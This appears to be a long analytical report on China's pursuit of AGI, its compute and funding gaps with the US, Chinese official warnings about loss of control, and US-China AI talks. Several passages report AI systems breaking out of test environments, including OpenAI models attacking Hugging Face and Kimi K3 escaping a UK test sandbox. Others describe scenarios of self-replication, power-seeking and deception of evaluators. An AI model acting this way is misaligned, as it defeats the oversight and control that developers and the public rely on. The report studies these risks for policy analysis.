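The industry ministry's plans were smaller still. After the Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能 in April 2023, the ministry included it in a funding round alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. Projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, by 2025. American companies were then building clusters of about 100,000. One funding round doesn't limit what the state will spend, but a ministry that expected to reach AGI by using more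 computing power than the Americans would not have set so low a target. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had a budget of only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) of CSET, in *Wuhan's AI Development*, call AGI a goal of China's national government as well as of DeepSeek. They think building one giant data centre is the American method, and they describe a different approach in China. In Wuhan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei are putting AI into local industry and commerce. A Peking University institute there has built a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society that draws on data about real people and public services. Officials hope to use it to test policies and monitor crowds, and its developers also see it as a training ground for embodied AGI. In January 2025 China's main science funding agency included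 simulations of this kind in its guide for AGI research.

The state also pays for large language models, brain-inspired systems and hybrids of the two. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that Western companies could struggle to switch to other approaches if large models fall short. Funding several methods makes sense if nobody knows which will work.

But the bet in Wuhan is small by American standards. The city's main AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, or 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The time needed to train a model is the number of calculations divided by the speed:

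T = C / R

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations and, more speculatively, that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. Running only this work at full speed, the Wuhan centre would need about four months to train DeepSeek-V3.2 and 40 years to train Grok 4. Supporters of the embodied approach reply that a machine that learns from the world needs less data. They could be right, but the Chinese models closest to the American frontier, such as Kimi, Qwen and GLM, are all large language models trained in much the usual way.

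China's leadership seems to want to keep AGI within the country's reach and is willing to fund several modest attempts to build it. So far, it hasn't sacrificed many other priorities to do so.

### What the companies want

Martin Chorzempa claims that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. Because his claim is about companies, it is compatible with nearly everything Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote about advisers and leaders. It conflicts more directly with the view of Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings. In the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is convinced AI will transform the economy but not fixated on human-level machines. He said that some founders talk about AGI, but for the most part it isn't their overriding goal.

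In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan describes China as competing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products. Chinese developers save computing power by using models that activate only some of their parts for each word and by storing numbers in four or eight bits instead of more precise formats. They have overtaken American developers in total downloads on Hugging Face. ByteDance has helped launch a phone whose assistant operates other apps by itself, and several companies are trying to mass-produce humanoid robots.

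This is a good description of what the companies do, but it is weak evidence of their motives. A laboratory that wanted AGI as badly as OpenAI does but had a fraction of its chips would also work obsessively on efficiency, and it would need to sell its cheaper models to pay for the next one.

Events since June have supported Chorzempa's view. The leaked remarks of DeepSeek's founder appeared in July, and Zhipu announced its "self-training" plans in September. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs, whose own impression in November was that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). If he is right, the companies are in a commercial race for a very valuable product but don't think the winner gains power over everyone else. Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who gave a keynote on superintelligence,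 is an obvious exception.

R. David Edelman, who advised President Obama on technology, reversed the usual contrast on the same podcast as Chan. He said that talk of a race is more of a rationalisation in the United States and "more baked into the dynamic in China", where competing is a political and economic imperative. He agrees, however, that China is racing to apply AI rather than to build AGI.

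### Money and computing power

American spending is far larger. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the four companies' planned capital spending at about $725 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025. These totals somewhat overstate AI spending because capital budgets also cover things like Amazon's warehouses.

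When Alibaba announced its three-year commitment in early 2025, it was the largest by a private Chinese company for AI infrastructure. It comes to about $17.5 billion a year, around a sixth of what the four American companies each spent on average in 2025 and a tenth of the average they planned for 2026. Wu has since promised more, but keeping up with the American companies would take several times as much.

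State money narrows the gap only a little. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. The Stargate data-centre project, led by OpenAI, then had a target of $100 billion a year. The Bank of China's support also comes partly as loans and insurance, and it covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. The third round of the "Big Fund", worth $47 billion, is for semiconductors, which China would want for its economy and military even if it had no interest in AGI.

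Caixin Global (2026) gives another figure from Stanford's AI Index, $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States. This counts investors' money, so it should not be added to the companies' spending on data centres. Comparing it with private investment in China would leave out most Chinese state funding.

The gap between the largest American and Chinese training runs is even wider than the 16-fold gap in total computing power that 80,000 Hours estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Grok 4 took roughly 33 times as many, though the estimates for both models are speculative and Grok 4 is an extreme case. GPT-5 took perhaps 11 times as many calculations as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

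Chinese companies are also short of income. 80,000 Hours reports that the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and Fortune (2026) lists tighter capital and a smaller pool of profits at home among their constraints. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that a price war could keep China's AI industry unprofitable until 2030.

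In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian doubts that China's other strengths could make up for this. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, she points out, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power doesn't help without advanced chips and memory to run on it. She also disputes that China has an advantage in talent. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She argues more generally that Americans mistake Beijing's published ambitions for achievements.

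### How far behind are Chinese models?

Recent estimates of the capability gap range from almost nothing to nine months, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bloomberg Intelligence uses LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

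| Source | Period or date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months, or 8 points, on average |
| Caixin Global, citing Stanford | April 2026 | Scores of the top Chinese and American models | 2.7 percent |
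| The Business Times, citing Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Top LiveBench scores | 3 percent |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Top scores on the Artificial Analysis index | 47 against 65, perhaps 9 months |

The percentages are the least useful figures. DeepSeek's 81.1 on LiveBench is close to Anthropic's 83.4, but a gap of 2.3 points could take a week or a year to close. Only three of the 15 best models on that test were Chinese. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, after several American releases, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

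Epoch's figure of four months needs care for two reasons. It compares open models with closed ones, so it leaves out any closed Chinese model, although the strongest open models in Epoch's data were Chinese. It also looks backwards, at how long ago the leaders had the score that the followers have now. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score five months earlier. We can also ask how long the followers would need to reach the leaders' present score. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. For followers improving at that rate,

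months to catch up = 12 · gap / 14

so a gap of 8 points is worth about seven months. The two answers differ because scores rise in jumps when companies release new models.

By November the gap had apparently widened. Artificial Analysis had changed its method, so the score of 47 against 65 can't be compared with the July rankings. Nine months is the upper end of an estimate. Epoch put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic has since released a stronger model. The best estimate seems to be half a year or somewhat more.

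Being behind doesn't settle whether China is racing. If anything, staying within seven months of the United States with a sixteenth of the computing power suggests that Chinese laboratories are trying very hard, though distillation of American models explains part of how they have kept up.

### Unable or unwilling?

Export controls make all of these figures hard to interpret. A country that can't buy enough chips to race will look much like one that doesn't want to. Let W be the computing power that China would use for frontier AI if it could buy freely, and A the amount it can get. The amount it actually uses is then

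U = min(W, A)

If China uses everything it can get, outsiders learn only that it wants at least that much. It might want slightly more or 50 times more. Low spending is therefore weak evidence of low ambition as long as the controls hold. The best evidence comes from times when the amount China could get changed, which happened twice in 2026.

When Washington increased the supply by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. If Chinese leaders had expected AGI within two or three years and thought it would decide everything, they would have taken every chip on offer. Beijing acted as if no finish line were near, as Washington did when it licensed the sales. But China could still be in a longer race. If its leaders expect Washington to cut them off again, it makes sense to accept slower progress now in exchange for a secure domestic supply later.

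The supply shrank in the autumn, when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu reportedly postponed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and data centres in the region had spare capacity. This suggests that Zhipu had been using all the computing power it could get and wanted more. American companies were also making distillation harder at the time, which may have contributed to the wider slowdown. Even so, the two episodes suggest that Chinese companies know they are short of chips, but that the government is willing to keep them short for a while.

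The sceptical side of ChinaTalk's staged debate gave another argument that China is unwilling to race for AGI. China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but they went to many small data centres, some of which stood half idle. The sceptic concluded that China had enough chips but did not believe in AGI. That conclusion is hasty, because the chips had many owners, who had bought them for different purposes, and chips of different makes in different cities are hard to combine for a single training run. But a state that mobilised its whole system for AGI would at least have tried to bring some of them together.

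Several observations would tell us more:

- If the planned national computing network gives one or two laboratories most of its spare capacity for training, the state is probably racing. If thousands of small companies get it, the aim is diffusion.
- Beijing could excuse leading laboratories from its limits on foreign chips. That would mean it had put speed ahead of self-reliance.
- A company that uses most of its chips for research and training, while turning away paying customers, wants AGI more than one that does the reverse.
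- The state could spend heavily on things that export controls don't touch. Qian reports that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Beijing could raise both without a single Nvidia chip.

The last of these seems the most informative, because China has the money to hire several thousand more researchers at much higher pay. No such programme has appeared, which is modest evidence that the government is unwilling rather than unable. The chip shortage weakens even this evidence, since researchers are less useful, and harder to attract, when they can't run their experiments.

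China could have a secret AGI project. Hannas and colleagues complain that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI, so the lack of a visible Manhattan Project is weaker evidence against one than it would otherwise be. But a secret laboratory would need chips from the same limited supply as China's known companies. A large one would leave those companies noticeably short of chips, and outsiders would probably see researchers disappear from conferences and journals.

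Being behind can be a reason to go faster. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to pose the dangers that Americans were debating. According to Mint's *AI race*, he said that developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would benefit from faster AI development.

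### Which earlier judgements no longer hold

In early 2025 ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won its debate, especially about the government, but warned that this could change. Some of the sceptic's best points no longer hold. Excluding DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major Chinese start-up was then worth more than $3.3 billion. In 2026 Zhipu raised more than that in a single round. The sceptic also doubted that Beijing wanted to pay for DeepSeek's path to AGI, but the Big Fund was due to join DeepSeek's first outside fundraising. The claim that belief is scarcer than chips is also harder to defend now that a company has postponed its models because it lacked chips.

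When Thompson interviewed specialists in September 2026, he found that the confident claim that China isn't "AGI-pilled" no longer held up for Chinese companies. Claims that Chinese models had caught up with American ones were common in January 2025 and again in the spring and summer of 2026, but each time new American models restored a lead of several months.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's central claim about the leadership has held up better. Beijing has added AGI to a five-year plan and allowed a chip fund to back a laboratory that wants to build it, but it has announced no central project and still judges its AI policy mainly by adoption. ChinaTalk said it would change its mind if the government or big investors began to concentrate resources radically and changed their public tone. Investors have started to do so with DeepSeek. The government could follow with the very large computing clusters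 its planners are considering, but it has not said who would use them.

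## What do Chinese elites say about losing control of AI?

Several Chinese laboratories are trying to build AI that improves itself. Chinese regulators have warned since 2024 that future AI might escape human control, and in November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, printed a warning about human survival. Official warnings have become much stronger in those two years, but official support for rapid development has hardly changed.

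### How the warnings changed

Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario to the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, written under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The drafters did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and then compete with humans for control.

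In September 2025 regulators revised the start of this scenario so that AI might "undergo sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", in the translation Mint printed, before it gathers resources and copies itself. Only the leap was new, since the first version already included self-replication and the struggle for control. If AI improves gradually, officials can tighten the rules when they see early signs of trouble, but they need safeguards in place before a sudden leap.

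Regulators also added the principle "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to the 2025 version. In a later commentary on the regulator's website, experts said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. The idea that AI might threaten humanity's survival therefore appeared on a government website at least two months before *Qiushi* printed it.

The third version came out on 14 September 2026. According to Mint, regulators now described AI as increasingly able to do tasks on people's behalf, interact with the physical world and deceive. Existing systems already do these things to some degree, whereas the scenarios of 2024 and 2025 were about the future. Deception is the most troubling addition because developers test safety mainly by watching how a model behaves, and a model that behaves well only when watched would pass these tests.

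In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that AI must always remain under human control. He asked for attention to both "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks. Intrinsic risks come from the technology itself, such as an agent doing something its designers never intended. Derivative risks come from how people use it, for example in fraud. Xi did not describe a leap in intelligence or a machine that seeks power. In the same speech he opposed "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", which Mint took as a jab at American chip controls. Officials can therefore quote him to support caution and to oppose export controls.

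Zhong did both in the July commentary on OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The commentary compares the OpenAI models to an exam candidate who leaves the hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers. It also explains the technical problem unusually clearly for a Party website. An AI can do harm without malice, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that uses up the whole Earth because its only goal is to make paper clips. An agent can also combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route that nobody foresaw, so checking that everything it says is safe doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. Zhong considers the risk real but insists that refusing to develop AI is not the answer.

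*Qiushi* printed the strongest warning on 16 November 2026. According to jacquesthibs, it described an "intelligence explosion" (or "burst") in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Nearly all of this had been said before. Regulators had written about a sudden leap, their experts had written about survival, and Zhong had explained how a machine's goals could cause disaster. *Qiushi*, which officials across the country read for guidance, brought these ideas together but did not call for slower development.

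| Date | Text | Danger described | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First safety framework | AI copies itself, seeks power and competes with humans | Guidance |
| September 2025 | Second safety framework | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Guidance |
| July 2026 | Xi's conference speech | Intrinsic and derivative risks, with no scenario | Direction for all officials |
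| September 2026 | Third safety framework | AI that acts for people and deceives them | Guidance |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* article | Intelligence explosion and a threat to human survival | Party theory journal |

### What "safety" covers

The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so Chinese officials use one word for what English-speaking specialists often separate into "AI safety" (accidents and loss of control) and "AI security" (attacks by people). Xi's 2014 "overall national security concept" extends 安全 to fields such as the economy, culture and technology, and makes political security its foundation. Political security means the Party's hold on power and the survival of the socialist system.

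Chen Yixin, the security minister, put political security first on his list of AI dangers in September. The Straits Times notes that he did not mention human extinction. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) contrasts his worry about the Party's grip on power with American worries about humanity's safety.

About ten days after the *Qiushi* article, Fu Xiaoqiang, president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, took a similar approach on the front page of *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he warned that deepfakes, "cognitive manipulation" and biased algorithms could damage social trust, shift public mood and interfere with state decisions. None of these harms requires AI to escape human control, and most involve people successfully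 using it for purposes the Party dislikes.

Keeping an AI system politically acceptable is different from keeping it under control. A hypothetical chatbot that criticises the Party whenever its operator tells it to is a failure of political security, although the operator controls it completely. Censors can deal with it by filtering its answers. A hypothetical agent that repeats official positions perfectly while secretly copying itself to outside servers would pass a political test, although its developer has lost control of it. To deal with the agent, engineers would have to understand what it is trying to do, limit what it can reach and be able to switch it off.

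可控, "controllable", is also ambiguous. Xi wants AI to be 安全可控, which Global Times translates as "secure and controllable". Officials also use 自主可控, which means that China controls a technology instead of depending on foreign suppliers. Yang Jianlei used it this way in June 2026, when he called for an independent path in AI in *Red Flag Manuscript*, another Party journal. Replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's makes Chinese AI more controllable in this second sense but doesn't help developers control their models. Xi's phrase about human control is clearer because it specifies who should be in control.

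The two concerns can also conflict. Fu wants a national network that uses AI to combine data from many state bodies and detect technological, cyber, financial and biological threats in real time. Such a network might help the Party catch a dangerous agent early, but it would also give a complex AI system access to some of the state's most sensitive information, and people would become increasingly dependent on that system. Fu acknowledges that AI can create and amplify risks as well as detect them, but he proposes using more AI in response.

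### What binds developers

Chinese law is strictest about the content AI produces for the public. The generative AI rules of July 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China, and the authorities make chatbots follow the Party's positions and avoid disturbing social stability. The rules do not cover models that a company only develops or uses internally. This is a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and one of them had not been released. The rules would not have prevented the same accident at a Chinese laboratory, and other laws against hacking mostly punish it after the damage is done.

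The safety frameworks address the danger more directly, but they are only guidance and don't specify which tests a company should run or when it should stop training. Regulators have been more specific about agents. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines under which developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. Loss of control in this sense is a much smaller danger than the one in the frameworks. It would include an agent deleting a company's records by mistake, which the company could stop and perhaps repair. Chinese guidelines also usually rank below regulations and rarely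 set their own penalties, so regulators would need other rules to punish a company that ignored them.

Outside checks are also mostly voluntary. Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties and provide for outside researchers to test and audit open models. Reuters found no Chinese proposal for independent monitors inside AI companies of the kind Anthropic has promised. Open models partly make up for this because researchers anywhere can examine them, but only after the developer has published the weights and can no longer take them back.

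An AI law could close some of these gaps. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official in charge of AI affairs, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Fu also wants faster legislation on AI, data security and biotechnology, because "technology runs ahead and institutions behind". Neither has said whether the law should cover unreleased models, so it might mostly add to existing rules on content and data.

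### Zeng Yi and the scientists

Zeng Yi, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who discussed superintelligence in *People's Daily* in January 2026, goes much further than the regulators. In the Chinese text (人民日报, 2026), he says developers can deal with short-term problems, such as leaks of private data and false information, by attacking their own models, fixing the weaknesses they find and testing again. The long-term problem is superintelligence, and he doubts that today's methods will make it do what people want.

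His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This works reasonably well if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. But a superintelligence might propose plans that no human could judge, or learn to please its raters without sharing their aims. Zeng thinks the method will probably fail and wants entirely new ones. Ideally, he says, a superintelligence would develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, because it may become self-aware and rules imposed from outside may not hold.

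This idea is attractive but hard to check, because nobody knows how to tell real altruism in a machine from a convincing imitation. It also fits poorly with Xi's demand, because even a good machine would be outside human control if its conscience led it to refuse an order from its owner or the Party. A July commentary in *Qiushi*, published under the pen name Wen Ping, took the simpler position that technology should always remain a human tool. Zeng doubts that rules alone can keep a superintelligence as a tool.

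Zeng also says that it is better to slow down slightly and make AI safe than to rush humanity into a danger it could not recover from. He wants to avoid an arms race and create an international body with the power to act. Slowing down is the main part of his proposal that the official texts leave out. *People's Daily* published the idea, but China Daily labeled the English version as opinion and noted that the views were not necessarily its own.

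By July Zeng was speaking more bluntly. According to Guancha, he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction "has always existed", and that people must not forget their responsibility to control AI. He may have chosen a stronger line because many of the diplomats and scholars at the forum are foreign. But a Chinese news site used the remark as its headline, so it is hard to dismiss as meant only for foreigners.

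Other senior Chinese scientists have worked with foreign colleagues since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, started the series with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from Zhang's institute, describes the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026. Participants signed a statement calling for international cooperation against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some hacking methods that only states have today.

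The statement is good evidence that some of China's best-known computer scientists take extreme risks from AI seriously. It is weaker evidence of their views on loss of control, because it is about people using AI to attack others. Governments can agree on that threat more easily, since Chen worries about AI-assisted hacking too. The scientists may have chosen it for that reason or because they thought it more urgent.

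Gao Wen, who told the Hong Kong forum that development comes first, usually takes the other side, but SIA reports that he would restrict systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Zeng fears the same systems, so the two men disagree mainly about whether to slow AI in general. Such restrictions could affect Chinese companies more than Gao suggests, because a model that designs its own successor comes close to changing its own goals, and Zhipu has announced that it wants a "fully self-training" system.

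### "A first-world problem"

Many people who build Chinese models seem less worried. Some engineers at leading laboratories consider the apocalypse a first-world problem, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint. They say Chinese models trail American ones by months or more, and the technology is too immature to threaten humanity's existence. Zilan Qian told the *Journal* that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society.

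The lag is a weak reason for calm. If Chinese laboratories are about half a year behind, a danger that appears in an American model in January could appear in a Chinese one by summer, leaving Chinese engineers little time to prepare unless the Americans had published a solution. Despite the lag, Chinese models already show signs of trouble. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a closed test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though this was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

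At least one Chinese company, Zhipu, does not treat the danger as remote. In July its co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend two years on self-improving AI in what he called the "Touch High Project". He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes its decisions. Zhipu would need more money to keep that promise, because its plans for its latest fundraising leave only about $2 billion for everything except new models and self-training. The safety research is also easier to postpone than the work on self-improving AI.

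Some Party theorists reject the fear of losing control on principle. In *Red Flag Manuscript*, Yang attributed panic about machines replacing people to ignorance about the technology. In his Marxist account, AI is an instrument of production without consciousness, values or moral responsibility, and its purpose is to free people from dull and dangerous work. He may be right that AI has no consciousness, but a machine can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, as in the paper-clip example Zhong gave on *Qiushi*'s website six weeks later.

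Chinese media were not all dismissive either. The *Global Times* report of 10 September that Cowhig translated included the caveat that the Anthropic researchers did not think the danger was imminent. On the same day, *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm", 2026), from the news site Guancha (观察者网), relayed an essay by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and stated that humans were probably losing their understanding and control of AI.

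The Guancha article compared AI researchers to gardeners, who grow a model from data and computing power without writing the rules by which it thinks. It also explained why supervision is becoming harder. Developers can look for bad intentions in the notes a model writes while it reasons, but they struggle to keep those notes free from outside influence as models mix their reasoning with external tools, conversations with people and messages from thousands of other agents.

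On 14 September, regulators published their new warning about deceptive AI, and the foreign ministry's spokesman complained of "fearmongering". Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had combined a call to slow AI with demands for tighter chip controls. The timing suggests that Beijing objected at least as much to the demands on China as to the fear itself. Commentators had been gentler with American warnings when those warnings had no obvious downside for China. But this comparison rests on only two articles from before Amodei's essay, and a foreign ministry has reasons to sound harsher than a news site.

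Two weeks after *Qiushi* warned about human survival, *Global Times* claimed that public discussion in China was more "clear-eyed" than in America. The newspaper mainly rejects the *New York Times* writer's prediction that China will panic and clamp down on its own companies. It does not quite deny the danger, since it also praises China's measures to keep AI safe.

These quotations don't show how many Chinese researchers share Zeng's fears. Scientists who sign international statements are probably more worried than their colleagues, and engineers who compete to release models have reason to be less worried. Only a representative survey could measure how common these fears are.

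### How much weight can the *Qiushi* article bear?

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls the November article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. His comparison rests on both the wording and the outlet, since experts had already mentioned human survival on the regulator's website.

Some read the article as the journal's own view, since publication in *Qiushi* does not make an argument policy. Its author presumably ranks below the top leaders, because few people would read it this way if Xi or another top leader had signed it. The pieces by Yang, Wen Ping and Zhong also show that Party theorists have not settled on one account of AI. Even so, editors at the Party's main theory journal are unlikely to have mentioned a threat to human survival by accident. At the least, officials can now raise the subject without seeming to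 copy American alarm.

Others see a policy signal. The article fits a sequence of warnings that grew stronger and moved from a regulator to the top leader and then to the Party's theory journal. Fu's call for faster legislation and preparation for the worst case also supports this reading. But a policy change normally requires someone to act, and the article contained no request for companies to slow down. If it was a signal, its most likely purpose was to prepare officials for stricter rules on the most advanced models. A binding duty to test unreleased models, or later Politburo readouts that mention an intelligence explosion, would be much stronger evidence.

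The article may also have prepared the ground for diplomacy. It appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Chinese officials would find such an agreement easier to defend at home if a Party journal had already explained the danger. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though. *Qiushi* comes out twice a month, or about every 15 days. If the date of an article had nothing to do with the meeting, the chance that its issue would come out in the three days before it would still be about

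3 / 15 = 20 percent

A one-in-five coincidence is not remarkable, and the article could have looked well timed if it had appeared near any of the presidents' meetings or the talks between their officials.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the Party's theorists adopted a warning that regulators and scientists had developed over two years, but not Zeng's advice to slow down. The warning may still have helped Chinese diplomats, whether or not anyone planned it. If the Party has accepted the warning, it should appear again in Party journals after the talks end or break down, rather than fade as it would if it was mainly meant for the meeting.

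## What have Beijing and Washington proposed and agreed on advanced AI?

When *Qiushi* printed its warning in November 2026, Chinese and American officials had been talking about AI on and off for two and a half years. They have not signed a treaty or joint statement on AI. Their promises are political and not legally binding, and the separate accounts the two governments published after each meeting often differ on what was promised.

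### Geneva and Lima

Officials from the Biden administration met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first talks between the two governments on AI's risks. They announced no agreement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had taken a stern position on American restrictions.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at Biden's National Security Council, remembers the exchanges of that period similarly. In Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), he says that American technical experts concentrated on safety and the Chinese on export controls. He concludes that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" because it cares most about catching up. His evidence supports a weaker claim, that Beijing thought chips belonged in a conversation about AI and Washington did not. Beijing may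 have kept returning to export controls to stall, but it may also have been stating what it wanted in return for an agreement.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest commitment so far, because both governments reported it in nearly the same words. It was also easy to make, since neither government was known to want AI to control its nuclear weapons, and it included no inspections. The agreement doesn't cover the systems that warn leaders of an attack, so a president could still have ten minutes to decide whether to launch because of a false warning from an AI system.

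### From "guardrails" to a dialogue

Little followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When they asked what kind, he said "the guardrails that we talk about all the time".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", which would include criminals and terrorists. Four days after Trump's remark, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The ministry's spokesman talked about the progress of civilisation and the well-being of the international community. Neither side had said publicly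 when they would meet or what would be on the agenda.

The two governments also explained the talks differently to their own publics. Bessent said the United States could hold them "because we are in the lead". Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing that lead, as Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit. Each explanation presents the other country as the weaker party, which may have helped both governments win support for the talks at home.

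The first session took place in September during the eighth round of trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry announced it on 24 September, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Ambassador Xie Feng also called it the first AI dialogue, though it was the first only under Trump and followed earlier talks in Geneva. Holding it within the trade talks lets Beijing raise chips as part of an agenda that already includes tariffs and export restrictions. Trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, but they are less well placed to judge how good a laboratory's safety tests are.

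### One summit, two texts

Trump ruled out limits on AI before the Washington summit had properly begun, posting on 24 September that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China's position was the same. At the White House that day, Xi said both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports both remarks. Xi had not asked for a slowdown, so the two positions were closer than they sounded, but Trump had no obvious reason to accept a new duty to control AI if he wanted to leave it as it was.

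The governments then published separate lists of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains China's list, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one.

| | Chinese list | White House fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
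| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI |
| Next exchange | "In November 2026" | "By November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For AI incidents | For SI incidents |
| What to call the technology | Nothing | Both countries agreed to say "super intelligence" |

Both governments promised to keep talking and to set up a channel, but neither promised to restrict any model, chip or company.

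The difference over the name seems to have arisen at the last moment. On the Monday of summit week, Bessent told reporters the talks were "going to be called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue". On Tuesday Trump announced that his administration would rename AI "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" makes it sound fake. After the talks he wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new name. The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this.

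The Foreign Ministry said that China respected the American choice of term and that the parties could keep talking "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This wording implies that they had not yet agreed. The ministry politely declined the term without contradicting Trump, and Chinese officials have continued to say "AI".

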